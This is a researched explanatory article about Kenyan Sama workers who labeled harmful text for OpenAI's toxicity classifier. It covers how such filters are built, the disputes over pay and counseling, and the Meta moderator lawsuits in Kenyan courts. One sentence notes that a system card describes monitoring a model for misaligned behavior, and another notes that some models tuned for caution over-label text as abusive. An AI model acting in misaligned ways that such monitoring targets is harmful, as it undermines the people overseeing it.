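# Kenyan data labelers and content moderators in the debate over AI safety and justice

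## How does labeling harmful text make a chatbot safer?

In November 2021, a year before it released the chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending passages of violent, hateful and sexual text to Kenya. Employees of the outsourcing firm Sama read each passage and labeled the kind of harm it contained, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects such text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, reported the workers' take-home pay, and people who disagree about the purpose of AI safety have argued over the case since.

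In data labeling, people mark examples, here pieces of text, with categories so that a machine-learning system can learn to assign the same categories itself. The labels are used to train a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise harmful. OpenAI supplied the text and bought the labels. Sama hired and paid the labelers, around three dozen people in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

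### Why a language model produces abuse

A language model such as GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, learns by predicting the next word across a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. This training doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. If people on the web tend to write slurs after certain phrases, a model that predicts well will produce them too.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran the web pages on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, an earlier model, through a widely used automatic detector called Perspective API. It classified about 4.3% of roughly 8 million documents as toxic, although OpenAI had already left out pages from a list of offensive Reddit forums. The researchers then gave several models the first halves of web sentences and sampled 25 continuations of each. GPT-3 produced at least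 one toxic continuation for half of the harmless openings. These figures depend on an imperfect detector. When three of the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs by hand, their judgments matched the detector's about 80% of the time.

Simply blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the share of harmless prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic text only from 48% to 43%. Further training on text that had scored as clean lowered the share to 23%, but this requires a way to tell clean text from toxic text at scale. People cannot do that by hand, since by Perrigo's account hundreds of them would have needed decades to get through GPT-3's training data. The sources of training data have not changed much since. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and mentions safety filtering before training.

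### Building the classifier

OpenAI researchers Markov, Zhang and colleagues published their method in August 2022 in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They thank "data workers" but name no labeling vendor, so it remains unknown whether Sama's labels were used for the model they describe. OpenAI has confirmed more generally that Sama's employees contributed to a detection tool that eventually became part of ChatGPT.

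Labeling starts with defining what counts as harmful. Markov and colleagues used five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and scored three severe kinds separately: sexual content involving minors, hateful text that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. They also specified what does not count, such as sex education or a hateful remark that someone quotes in order to comment on it. When instructions are vague, labelers rely on their own judgment and label text inconsistently, and the model learns from those inconsistent labels.

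The next step is to collect examples, and harmful ones are rare. Among the prompts that OpenAI sampled from its users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. A labeler reading a random sample would see almost only harmless text. The researchers therefore gave labelers some random passages, some that an early version of the classifier scored as probably harmful, and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. In their test of this technique, called active learning, about 40% of the passages it selected received at least one harmful label, against 3.4% of random ones. A labeler on such a project therefore sees roughly twelve times as much disturbing material per hundred passages as one reading a random sample. For categories with almost no examples, the researchers had GPT-3 write some from templates that specified details such as the narrator and the type of text.

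Then people read and label the text. Unclear cases go back to the client company. OpenAI's researchers held regular sessions on such cases and then rewrote the instructions. Perrigo found one in the documents on the Sama project. A labeler had an erotic story in which a character clearly did not consent at first but later seemed to. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the document contains no reply.

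OpenAI's auditors also checked the labels. For each category, they drew ten passages that labelers had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%, then compared the labelers' judgments with their own. They avoided plain accuracy as a measure because, if one passage in a thousand is harmful, a labeler who marks everything harmless is right 99.9% of the time.

Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. Markov and colleagues compared versions of the classifier trained on different data, testing them on real user traffic with a measure on which 1 is perfect. With about 90,000 public examples, the score for hateful text was 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labeled passages from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the same three steps gave 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621. Some of the last increase must come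 from the new examples' resemblance to the test data, but that resemblance is also why a company pays for fresh labels when public datasets are free. More labels do not fix every error. An earlier version rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and the researchers had to add contrasting examples to weaken the association.

A score blocks nothing until somebody sets a threshold above which the system acts. Suppose, in an invented example, that a chatbot produces 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

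| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops 15 more harmful messages, but it also stops 400 more harmless ones because harmless messages are so much more common. Real filters make similar mistakes on text *about* harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents a classifier for web pages, and most of the pages it wrongly flagged reported on harmful things. Better labels can improve the results at every threshold in the table, but whoever runs the filter still has to choose which threshold to use.

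Companies use the finished classifier to score users' prompts and the chatbot's answers, so that they can block an answer before anyone sees it. They also use it to score the next model's training text and remove the worst of it, which leaves the new model less abuse to imitate. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama's work contributed to both uses. In its system card for GPT-5, a safety document that accompanies a model's release, OpenAI again described using classifiers to keep material such as sexual content involving minors out of training data. This filtering can remove too much. Gehman and colleagues warned that detectors overrate the toxicity of African American English, so filtering with them could reduce the amount of text by Black authors in training data and make later models worse at handling such text.

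### Answer ranking and content moderation

Accounts of the Kenyan case often confuse this labeling with two other jobs. One is ranking answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes what a chatbot tends to write in the first place. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a labeling firm. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and OpenAI used such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other. OpenAI then trained the chatbot to write answers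 that score highly.

Ranking does reduce toxicity somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and their contractors also noted whether answers contained sexual or violent content. But the Sama workers Perrigo describes labeled text for a detector, a separate model that catches harmful text the chatbot still produces despite its own training.

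Content moderators, unlike labelers, review what users post on a platform and remove what breaks its rules. Sama also employed moderators in Nairobi, under a contract with Facebook, and they viewed images and videos of executions, rape and child abuse. The lawsuits against Meta, Facebook's owner, and Sama arose from that work. A moderator decides whether a live post stays up, while a labeler's decision becomes one of thousands of training examples. The difference may be slight for the workers, since both have to read or view the material before they can judge it.

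### How far AI-generated labels have replaced human ones

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was already helping to produce labels for training classifiers and that people then reviewed those labels. Some developers have since automated much more of this work. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter for the gaming platform Roblox. Language models wrote harmful requests for the project, the replies to them and the labels. Human experts labeled a reference set, on which GPT-4o, the developers' benchmark, caught about 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

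Even the reference set can be built without human labelers. For *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025), the researchers generated test passages synthetically, had three models label them, and kept the about 2,300 passages for which at least two models confirmed the intended categories. This is cheap, but agreement between models is weak evidence if they err in the same direction, as they sometimes do. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues, cites work in which some model families consistently labeled too little text as abusive, while others, which their developers had tuned for caution, labeled too much.

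Another approach avoids most of the bulk labeling. A conventional classifier has to infer the rules from labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that reads a written policy along with the text to be judged, so a developer can change a rule by editing the policy instead of collecting thousands of new examples. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies in this form. The approach still relies on people, since OpenAI built the original version of the system by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples can still do better. Because the newer method is slow and expensive to run, the company uses small conventional classifiers to decide which content to check with it.

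Some of the newest filters are still trained on human labels. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the chip maker NVIDIA's filter for text and images. Material labeled by in-house annotators made up the largest share of its training data, though translation into 12 languages probably increased that share. Synthetic examples were used where harmful material was scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce.

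People still write the rules, label the data that developers use to check the machines, correct AI labels and decide borderline cases. Kath and colleagues write that automation "often shifts rather than eliminates the need for human judgment". *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested AI moderators on data from ten human-labeled collections, found weaknesses and argued for keeping people involved. All of this evidence concerns particular systems, and none of it shows what share of the work people still do across the industry. A company in OpenAI's 2021 position could probably manage today with far fewer human labels for English text. The passages that still reached a person would more often be ones the models could not classify.

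### Two senses of safety

So far, "safety" has meant that a chatbot does not produce harmful text. It can also mean preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, whether people misuse the systems or the systems act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both. It reports how the model handles conversations about self-harm and violence, says that the model has reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking capability, and describes monitoring for misaligned behavior. The Kenyan labels concern the first kind of safety. There is a technical link to the second, since Markov and colleagues suggested that classifiers like theirs could in the longer term help make very capable systems reliable where the stakes are high.

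People divide in roughly the same way over whether to prioritize near-term harms or existential risk. Near-term harms are those that AI and its production cause now, such as labor exploitation, discrimination and surveillance. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Those who put near-term harms first argue that these harms have identifiable victims and available remedies, and that speculation about catastrophe draws money and political attention away from them. Those who put existential risk first reply that such a catastrophe would be irreversible and would affect everyone, including the people AI harms today, and that precautions have to come before the danger is obvious. People who think both matter can still disagree about how to divide effort between them and whether work on one takes anything from the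 other.

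## What did TIME find about the workers, and what do the companies dispute?

People on all sides of that argument get most of their facts about the Kenyan labelers from Perrigo's TIME article of January 18, 2023. He read hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

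The project was small. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and roughly three dozen labelers did the work. Perrigo interviewed four of them. His evidence is stronger on what OpenAI and the workers were paid, because he had the contracts and could check wages against payslips, than on quotas and counseling, where he relied mainly on the workers' own accounts.

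### Pay, quotas and counseling

Most of the labelers were "agents", the most junior grade. Three employees told Perrigo that agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They also received a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. After tax this came to at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 for an agent who exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour.

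Sama disputed TIME's account of the workers' pay, quota and counseling. The table compares the two accounts and includes some calculations. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, at a time when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

| | Perrigo's account | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| OpenAI's $12.50 as a multiple of that pay | 6.3 to 9.5 | 3.3 to 8.6 |
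| Pay compared with the $1.52 minimum | 13% below to 32% above | 4% below to 146% above |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Minutes available per passage, without breaks | 2.2 to 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The two sides nearly agree on the pay of the most junior workers. Sama's lowest figure is only two cents above what Perrigo says an agent could earn by exceeding every target. They differ more on the highest pay, and Sama declined to tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74. An article excerpted by Longreads quotes Sama giving the same range for its moderators in Kenya, so the range may not be specific to the OpenAI project.

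Under both accounts, the lowest-paid labelers took home less than the minimum wage for receptionists. This doesn't show that Sama broke the law, because Kenya has no universal minimum wage. A legal minimum also normally applies to pay before tax, so comparing it with take-home pay exaggerates the shortfall.

The $12.50 was the price of a service, not a wage. Sama told Perrigo that it covered "all costs", including infrastructure, the labelers' salaries and benefits, and the quality analysts and team leaders who worked only on the project. Outsourcing firms normally charge this way, but Sama gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the difference between the $12.50 and the labelers' pay went on running the project and how much was profit.

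The disagreement over quotas is harder to explain, since the workers' figure is two to three and a half times Sama's. Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. To finish 250 passages of 1,000 words in a shift, a labeler would have to read about 460 words a minute, roughly twice as fast as most adults read, so a quota of 250 was feasible only if most passages were short.

The published totals allow a rough check on the disputed quota. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, which at $12.50 an hour buys 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. At 70 passages a shift, workers would have read about 93,000 passages; at 150, about 200,000. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's quota better if one person read each passage once. This is weak evidence because several people may have labeled the same passage, quality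 analysts reread the agents' work, and workers do not always meet their targets.

The two accounts of counseling could both be partly true, because a firm can offer therapy at any hour and still set targets that leave no time for it. Sama described what employees were entitled to, while workers told Perrigo that they seldom attended sessions because of pressure to be productive. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions.

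OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers decline any task without penalty. OpenAI did not say whether it had checked any of this during the work.

### The image pilot and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a different OpenAI project, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law. The project seems to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which also builds image generators, said only that labeling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them, about 56 cents each. The document listed some images under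 "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse, and others under its codes for severe sexual content and graphic violence.

The companies disagree about who was responsible for the illegal category. Sama said that the agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" naming illegal categories after the work had begun. Sama's staff in East Africa objected, and the company stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other projects with OpenAI. It also dismissed employees who it said had not vetted the request properly. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 content and had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt to collect it.

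OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. It first confirmed receiving images in several categories, including C4, but later said that it had not opened the files and so could not confirm what they contained. Its first statement may have meant only that the batch carried those codes. The additional instructions would probably show who asked for what, but neither company has published them.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. The image pilot is one explanation for the early end. Sama's human resources staff gave the labelers another, that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. But four employees told Perrigo they had heard that the real cause was his earlier article, published on February 14, about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to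 senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing suggests that the publicity probably played a part, but the images may also have been a reason, since the pilot and the article fell in the same month.

When the work ended, most of the labelers moved to other projects that paid less and had no bonus for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. The bonus had made up almost 30% of an agent's pay before commission. One worker recalled that when managers announced the decision, the labelers answered that the job was how they provided for their families.

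### Labelers who gave their names

Four months after the TIME article, Kantrowitz (2023) published interviews with two former members of the project in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*. Richard Mathenge had led a team of labelers, and Mophat Okinyi was a quality analyst on that team. Kantrowitz calls the work reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Mathenge describes sorting explicit passages into categories, which matches the labeling for a toxicity classifier.

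Mathenge had not applied for this work. Sama hired him in 2021, assigned him to work on images for self-driving cars and transferred him when that project finished. He told Kantrowitz that any job was a blessing during the pandemic, so he was in no position to weigh the drawbacks. Okinyi reported insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and said his wife had left him after seeing him change. Both men also took some satisfaction in what they had helped build, and Mathenge said the team was "very proud" of it.

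The two men support what Perrigo's sources said about counseling. Mathenge remembered a counselor who arrived "at some point", asked basic questions and seemed unqualified to him. He put the pay at about $1 an hour and sometimes less, which is lower than Perrigo's figure. He may have meant basic salary, since Perrigo's lowest figure would fall to about 94 cents without the bonus for explicit content.

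Other outlets have since confirmed parts of the story. Karen Hao traveled to Kenya for *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 and wrote about the labelers again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In the Journal's podcast episode *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023), she discussed quality analysts who said the work had harmed their mental well-being. Another Journal episode based on her reporting, *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), reported that wages were often two to three dollars an hour. That is more than Perrigo's agents took home, but analysts earned more than agents, and the podcast's figure may be before tax.

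The American broadcaster CBS also obtained documents about OpenAI's agreement with Sama. According to WeeTracker's *OpenAI Paid Sama $12 An Hour Per Worker*, CBS found that Sama received about $12 an hour for each worker and the worker received $2. Sama answered that it pays a fair wage for the region. One worker CBS interviewed disagreed with that standard, arguing that a company should not pay less for a job because the person doing it is in Kenya. The two sides roughly agree on these sums but disagree about whether to judge a wage by local pay or by what the same work would earn in the United States.

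The evidence of psychological harm is consistent but narrow. It comes from workers' own accounts, and only a handful of the three dozen or so have spoken. The workers hurt most had the strongest reason to come forward. Mathenge and Okinyi may also have been among Perrigo's anonymous sources, in which case their interviews add names and detail but no new witnesses. Perrigo himself needed some convincing that text could traumatize people. In *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), he told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that he had found it much easier to see how images and videos could. One of his sources explained that the effect built up over weeks and months of daily reading.

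### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the labelers. They said that their temporary contracts had not properly described the job and that the work had left them with severe mental illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder. As Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, reported, they asked parliament to:

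- investigate Sama and other firms that do such work for foreign technology companies, and examine what the Ministry of Labour had done to protect the workers;
- withdraw the licenses of companies that contribute to exploitation;
- regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and extend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers;
- recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

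The petitioners said that they had received no psychosocial support at all, which goes further than the earlier testimony. Mathenge had described a counselor two months before, and Perrigo's sources had called the sessions rare. The petitioners may have meant that nothing they received was good enough to count as support. The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* adds the testimony of another worker, Korodi, who began to dream about the texts and bought antidepressants.

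In January, OpenAI told TIME that mental health care was Sama's responsibility. Responding to the petition in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, however, a spokesperson called the labeling "challenging work" and said that the company sets and shares its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. OpenAI did not say whether those standards had applied in Nairobi in 2021, and it did not answer the petitioners' claims about their illnesses. Sama told The Standard that it had not completed its "pilot project" with OpenAI. That description is odd, because Sama had delivered labels for months under three contracts.

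There is no sign that parliament took up the petition. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) has 102 entries for petitions presented between November 2022 and March 2026, but the labelers' petition is not among them, and the tracker does not record its rejection either. It does include other petitions about technology. One from August 2023, which asked for a ban on TikTok, led to a committee report that the house adopted in February 2026. The official numbering has gaps, so some petitions may have received a number without reaching the floor.

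### Fairwork's assessment of Sama

Fairwork, a research project involving the University of Oxford that rates employers, has assessed Sama twice, first at the company's invitation (Fairwork, 2023) and again later (Fairwork, 2025). Both assessments cover how Sama treated its workers after it had given up content moderation. Neither covers the OpenAI project, which had ended about a year before the first assessment began.

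In 2023 Fairwork initially gave Sama zero out of ten, then raised the score to five after Sama supplied more evidence and promised or made 24 changes. Two years later Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of those changes, and the score fell to three. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked sufficient proof of good practice. Sama also refused the researchers access to its sites and did not approve a survey of all staff, so the researchers interviewed 32 workers found through unions, workers' groups and a public call. Okinyi, who by then ran an organization for technology workers, helped recruit them, so the assessment is not fully independent of the people who brought the original complaints.

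Some of the findings favor Sama. Its workers in Kenya earned more than the legal minimum and were paid on time, and it had stopped using software that monitored their screens. But interviewees said meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours until Sama changed its overtime policy in response to the assessment. If this was also true in 2021, it would help explain why labelers seldom used the counseling they were entitled to. Workers also told Fairwork they feared losing their contracts if they complained.

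In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, or about $238. Fairwork judged this below a living wage for a worker with dependents. An agent on the OpenAI project had earned almost the same in dollars, about $240 a month including the bonus for explicit content but before commission.

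## What have the union and the lawsuits against Meta and Sama established?

The lawsuits over Sama's Nairobi office concern work for Meta, mostly moderating Facebook, and OpenAI is not a defendant. They are relevant to the labelers' case because the same outsourcing firm employed both groups and the main legal question is whether a client company is legally responsible for workers whom another company hires and pays. Kenya's courts have settled that they can hear such claims against Meta. No court is known to have decided, in a full judgment after a trial, that Meta employed the moderators or that the work made them ill.

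### The union

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, voted in Nairobi to form a union. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, calls it the first union of content moderators in Africa. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported it.

It is unclear whether the union was ever registered, and it has no known collective agreement with any of the companies. A former moderator wrote in Tech Policy Press in 2024 that many ex-colleagues had joined the union but were by then scattered across Africa and still waiting for their pay. Some of the organizing has continued elsewhere, for instance in the group for technology workers that Okinyi, the former quality analyst, went on to run.

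A June 11, 2026 ruling by the Employment and Labour Relations Court (the labor court), which also hears the cases against Meta, may help future organizers. The dispute involved a plantation workers' union, a company and an outsourcing firm. According to The Standard's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (2026), outsourced workers may now join the union of their choice and benefit from the collective agreement at their workplace. Moderators would probably gain more from the right to join a union than from the right to benefit from a collective agreement. Outsourced plantation workers can ask for the same terms as permanent employees nearby, but moderators work in the outsourcing firm's own office for a client that denies being present in Kenya.

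### Daniel Motaung's petition

Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook for Sama until the firm dismissed him in 2019. He had led more than 100 fellow moderators in an attempt at collective action. In February 2022, he and other current and former employees described the job in Perrigo's TIME article "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop", which some labelers later blamed for the end of the OpenAI work. They spoke of widespread trauma, pay as low as $1.50 an hour and the suppression of a union, according to a later TIME report excerpted by MediaWell. Sama published a rebuttal two days after the original article.

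Motaung sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish, in May 2022. He alleged poor mental health support, irregular pay and union busting. He also alleged human trafficking, on the grounds that the job advertisements had not warned recruits what they would see. He wanted moderators in Nairobi to have the same psychological support as Facebook's staff elsewhere. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta did not comment directly on the suit but had said before that it took its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

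Meta asked the court to remove it from the case because it was a foreign company with no presence in Kenya. On February 6, 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused. Another judge of the same court explained two months later that Gakeri was not satisfied that he had jurisdiction over Meta, because Motaung's lawyers had never asked permission to serve the papers abroad. He kept Meta in the case so that they could ask. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) overstated the ruling by reporting it as a decision that Meta could be sued.

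They obtained permission in January 2024. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias (2026) sees the intervening year of technical argument as largely Meta's attempt to stall. But part of the delay resulted from the step that Motaung's own side had missed.

### The redundancies of January 2023

On January 10, 2023, Sama told its Facebook moderators at a meeting that their jobs would end. The decision affected 260 people, many of whom had moved to Kenya for the work because the Nairobi office covered the languages of eastern and southern Africa. Meta gave the moderation contract to another outsourcing firm, Majorel.

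Forty-three moderators went to court on March 20, and others joined them in April. News reports put the number of claimants between 183 and 187. The labor court's ruling in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) lists 183, though one name appears twice. The moderators argue that the redundancy was a sham, meant to punish them for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked at Sama.

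The claimants want their jobs back, a year's pay and up to 51 million shillings each in fixed damages, including 20 million for harm to their mental health. For 183 people, the fixed damages come to about 9.3 billion shillings, or roughly $70 million at 2023 exchange rates. They also want lifelong treatment and back pay at 400,000 shillings a month. *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says some of them had earned 60,000 ($414), by their own account. That report and others put the total claim at $1.6 billion, which is hard to derive from these demands. Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of the fund sought in a separate High Court case against Meta over hate speech in Ethiopia, so reporters may have confused the two.

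Meta argues that the moderators had written contracts only with Sama, so Meta had no say over the redundancies and no duty to provide medical care. The moderators reply that Meta controlled everything that mattered about the job. Posts reached them through Meta's own software, which recorded how long they spent on each one. Meta also wrote the rules they applied and set their targets. In their view, Sama was only a "conduit" that protected Meta from liability.

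Who employed the moderators also affects whether the dismissals were lawful. Kenya's Employment Act allows redundancy only when the work has become superfluous. If Sama was the only employer, it could say that it had left the moderation business and had no work for the moderators. If Meta was also an employer, the work still existed and had moved to Majorel.

Sama's evidence about its relationship with Meta is not entirely consistent. Its manager stated that Sama's Kenyan company had signed two contracts with Meta, one for moderation and one for data annotation. But she also stated that the parent company had signed the moderation contract and passed the work down, so that the Kenyan company had no direct legal relationship with Meta. She also admitted that Sama had kept the moderators on for an extra month at Meta's request, to give the new provider time to set up.

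On April 20, 2023, Justice Mathews Nduma ruled that the labor court could hear the case against Meta. He reasoned that the alleged violations had taken place in Kenya, and that someone who controls other people's work can violate their rights without a contract with them. He left it to the trial to determine whether Meta was "in fact and law" the employer.

### Orders won and lost

The moderators' greatest success came on June 2, 2023, in the labor court's ruling in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Justice Byram Ongaya called the two Meta companies the "primary and principal employers" and treated Sama as their agent. He found no valid reason for the redundancies, partly because the explanations he had heard differed: Sama said that it had chosen to leave moderation, while the moderators said that managers had told them Meta would not renew. He ordered the companies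 to:

- keep the moderators' contracts running until the end of the case;
- replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care;
- protect the foreign moderators from deportation.

He also barred Meta and Majorel from rejecting qualified applicants for having worked at Sama. His stated reasons were that Majorel did not seem to oppose the ban and that it restated existing law, so the order does not prove there was a blacklist.

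These were interim orders, which hold until a court decides the case and do not settle who is right. To obtain one, a claimant must show a prima facie case, meaning that the claim seems at first look more likely than not to succeed. The judge is not supposed to "hold a mini trial" at this stage. Supporters of the moderators presented the ruling as more conclusive. Foxglove (2023), the British nonprofit that backs the lawsuits, announced that the court had found the redundancy a sham and the whole mass dismissal invalid. Nothias writes that the court held Meta to be the "true employer".

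In August 2023 the parties agreed to mediation, which Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga was expected to lead. They had 21 days to reach an agreement. The talks had collapsed by October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had kept asking for more time and then refused to accept any responsibility. Her account is hard to check because the talks were confidential.

Meanwhile, the moderators said they had not received the wages due under the June orders, and asked the court to hold the companies in contempt. Nduma declined on December 7. According to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), he said that the companies "did various things which they thought were lawful" and had not breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously". He did not rule on whether they owed the wages.

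The Court of Appeal gave two judgments on September 20, 2024, and each side won one. In the first, the judges rejected Meta's appeals against the jurisdiction rulings of February and April 2023, so both lawsuits could go on. In the second, they set aside Ongaya's orders. According to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, they held that he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage.

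Many accounts mention only the first judgment. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* even concluded that Meta "can be held liable", which is true only in the sense that a trial might find it liable. The moderators lost the orders that had formally preserved their jobs in the second judgment, and the description of Meta as their principal employer no longer supports any order in force. That description is still useful to them as an indication of how one judge read the evidence.

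### The position in late 2026

Nduma was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without giving a new date, as Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported. On April 27 the news service allAfrica reported that the labor court had ruled in favor of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama. The only easy-to-find record of this report is a one-sentence summary on Ground News (2026), which does not show whether the court found the companies liable or decided a preliminary point. No text of the judgment or news of an appeal has surfaced.

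A preliminary ruling seems more likely. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described the February postponement as "delaying trial", which suggests that the rulings then due would have come before a trial. A month before the April ruling, Nothias also said the lawsuits could proceed to trial. In November 2026, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. A finding of liability against Meta would have been the first of its kind in Kenya and would probably have attracted much more coverage.

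### What the evidence on working conditions can show

In 2023, two of the claimants, Fasica Gebrekidan and Mahlet Yilma, gave the labor court detailed statements about the job, and Sama answered them point by point.

| | The moderators | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Yilma applied to be a call-center agent and learned only in training that she would moderate Facebook | The offer letter named the job, training included samples of the content, and recruits could refuse |
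| Speed | At most 60 seconds per item, and 500 to 1,000 items a day | No pressure to finish within 60 seconds, and no dismissals for slowness |
| Counseling | Counselors were unqualified and mostly nodded and listened | Accredited counselors were available at all hours, with a scheduled session every two weeks |
| Medical insurance | Barely enough to treat the damage | 1 million shillings for hospital stays and 50,000 for outpatient care, which nobody had reported using up |
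| Illness | Insomnia, migraines and flashbacks caused by the work | If the complaints were real, the work had not caused them |

Sama called Yilma's speed figures impossible, since 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would take more than 16 hours. But she described 60 seconds as the upper limit, and the instruction for videos was to watch the first and last 15 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 items take a little over eight hours, as do 500 items at 60 seconds each. Her range roughly fits a full working day, although the top of it leaves no time for breaks.

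On recruitment, both accounts can be accurate. Yilma's offer letter called her a content moderator, but she says she had no idea what that meant. She flew from Ethiopia to Nairobi four days after the date on the letter and saw what the work involved only after she arrived. A recruit who has just moved countries for a job has the right to refuse it, but would find that hard to do in practice.

There is little doubt that the material was disturbing. Gebrekidan, who reviewed posts about the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, testified that she stood up and screamed the first time she saw a killing on live video. Her team leader sent her to a counselor. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who began to see his friends' faces in the shadows a few weeks after he started the job. Sama itself screened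 recruits for resilience and gave moderators tools to blur images and mute videos, precautions that would have been unnecessary if the content were harmless.

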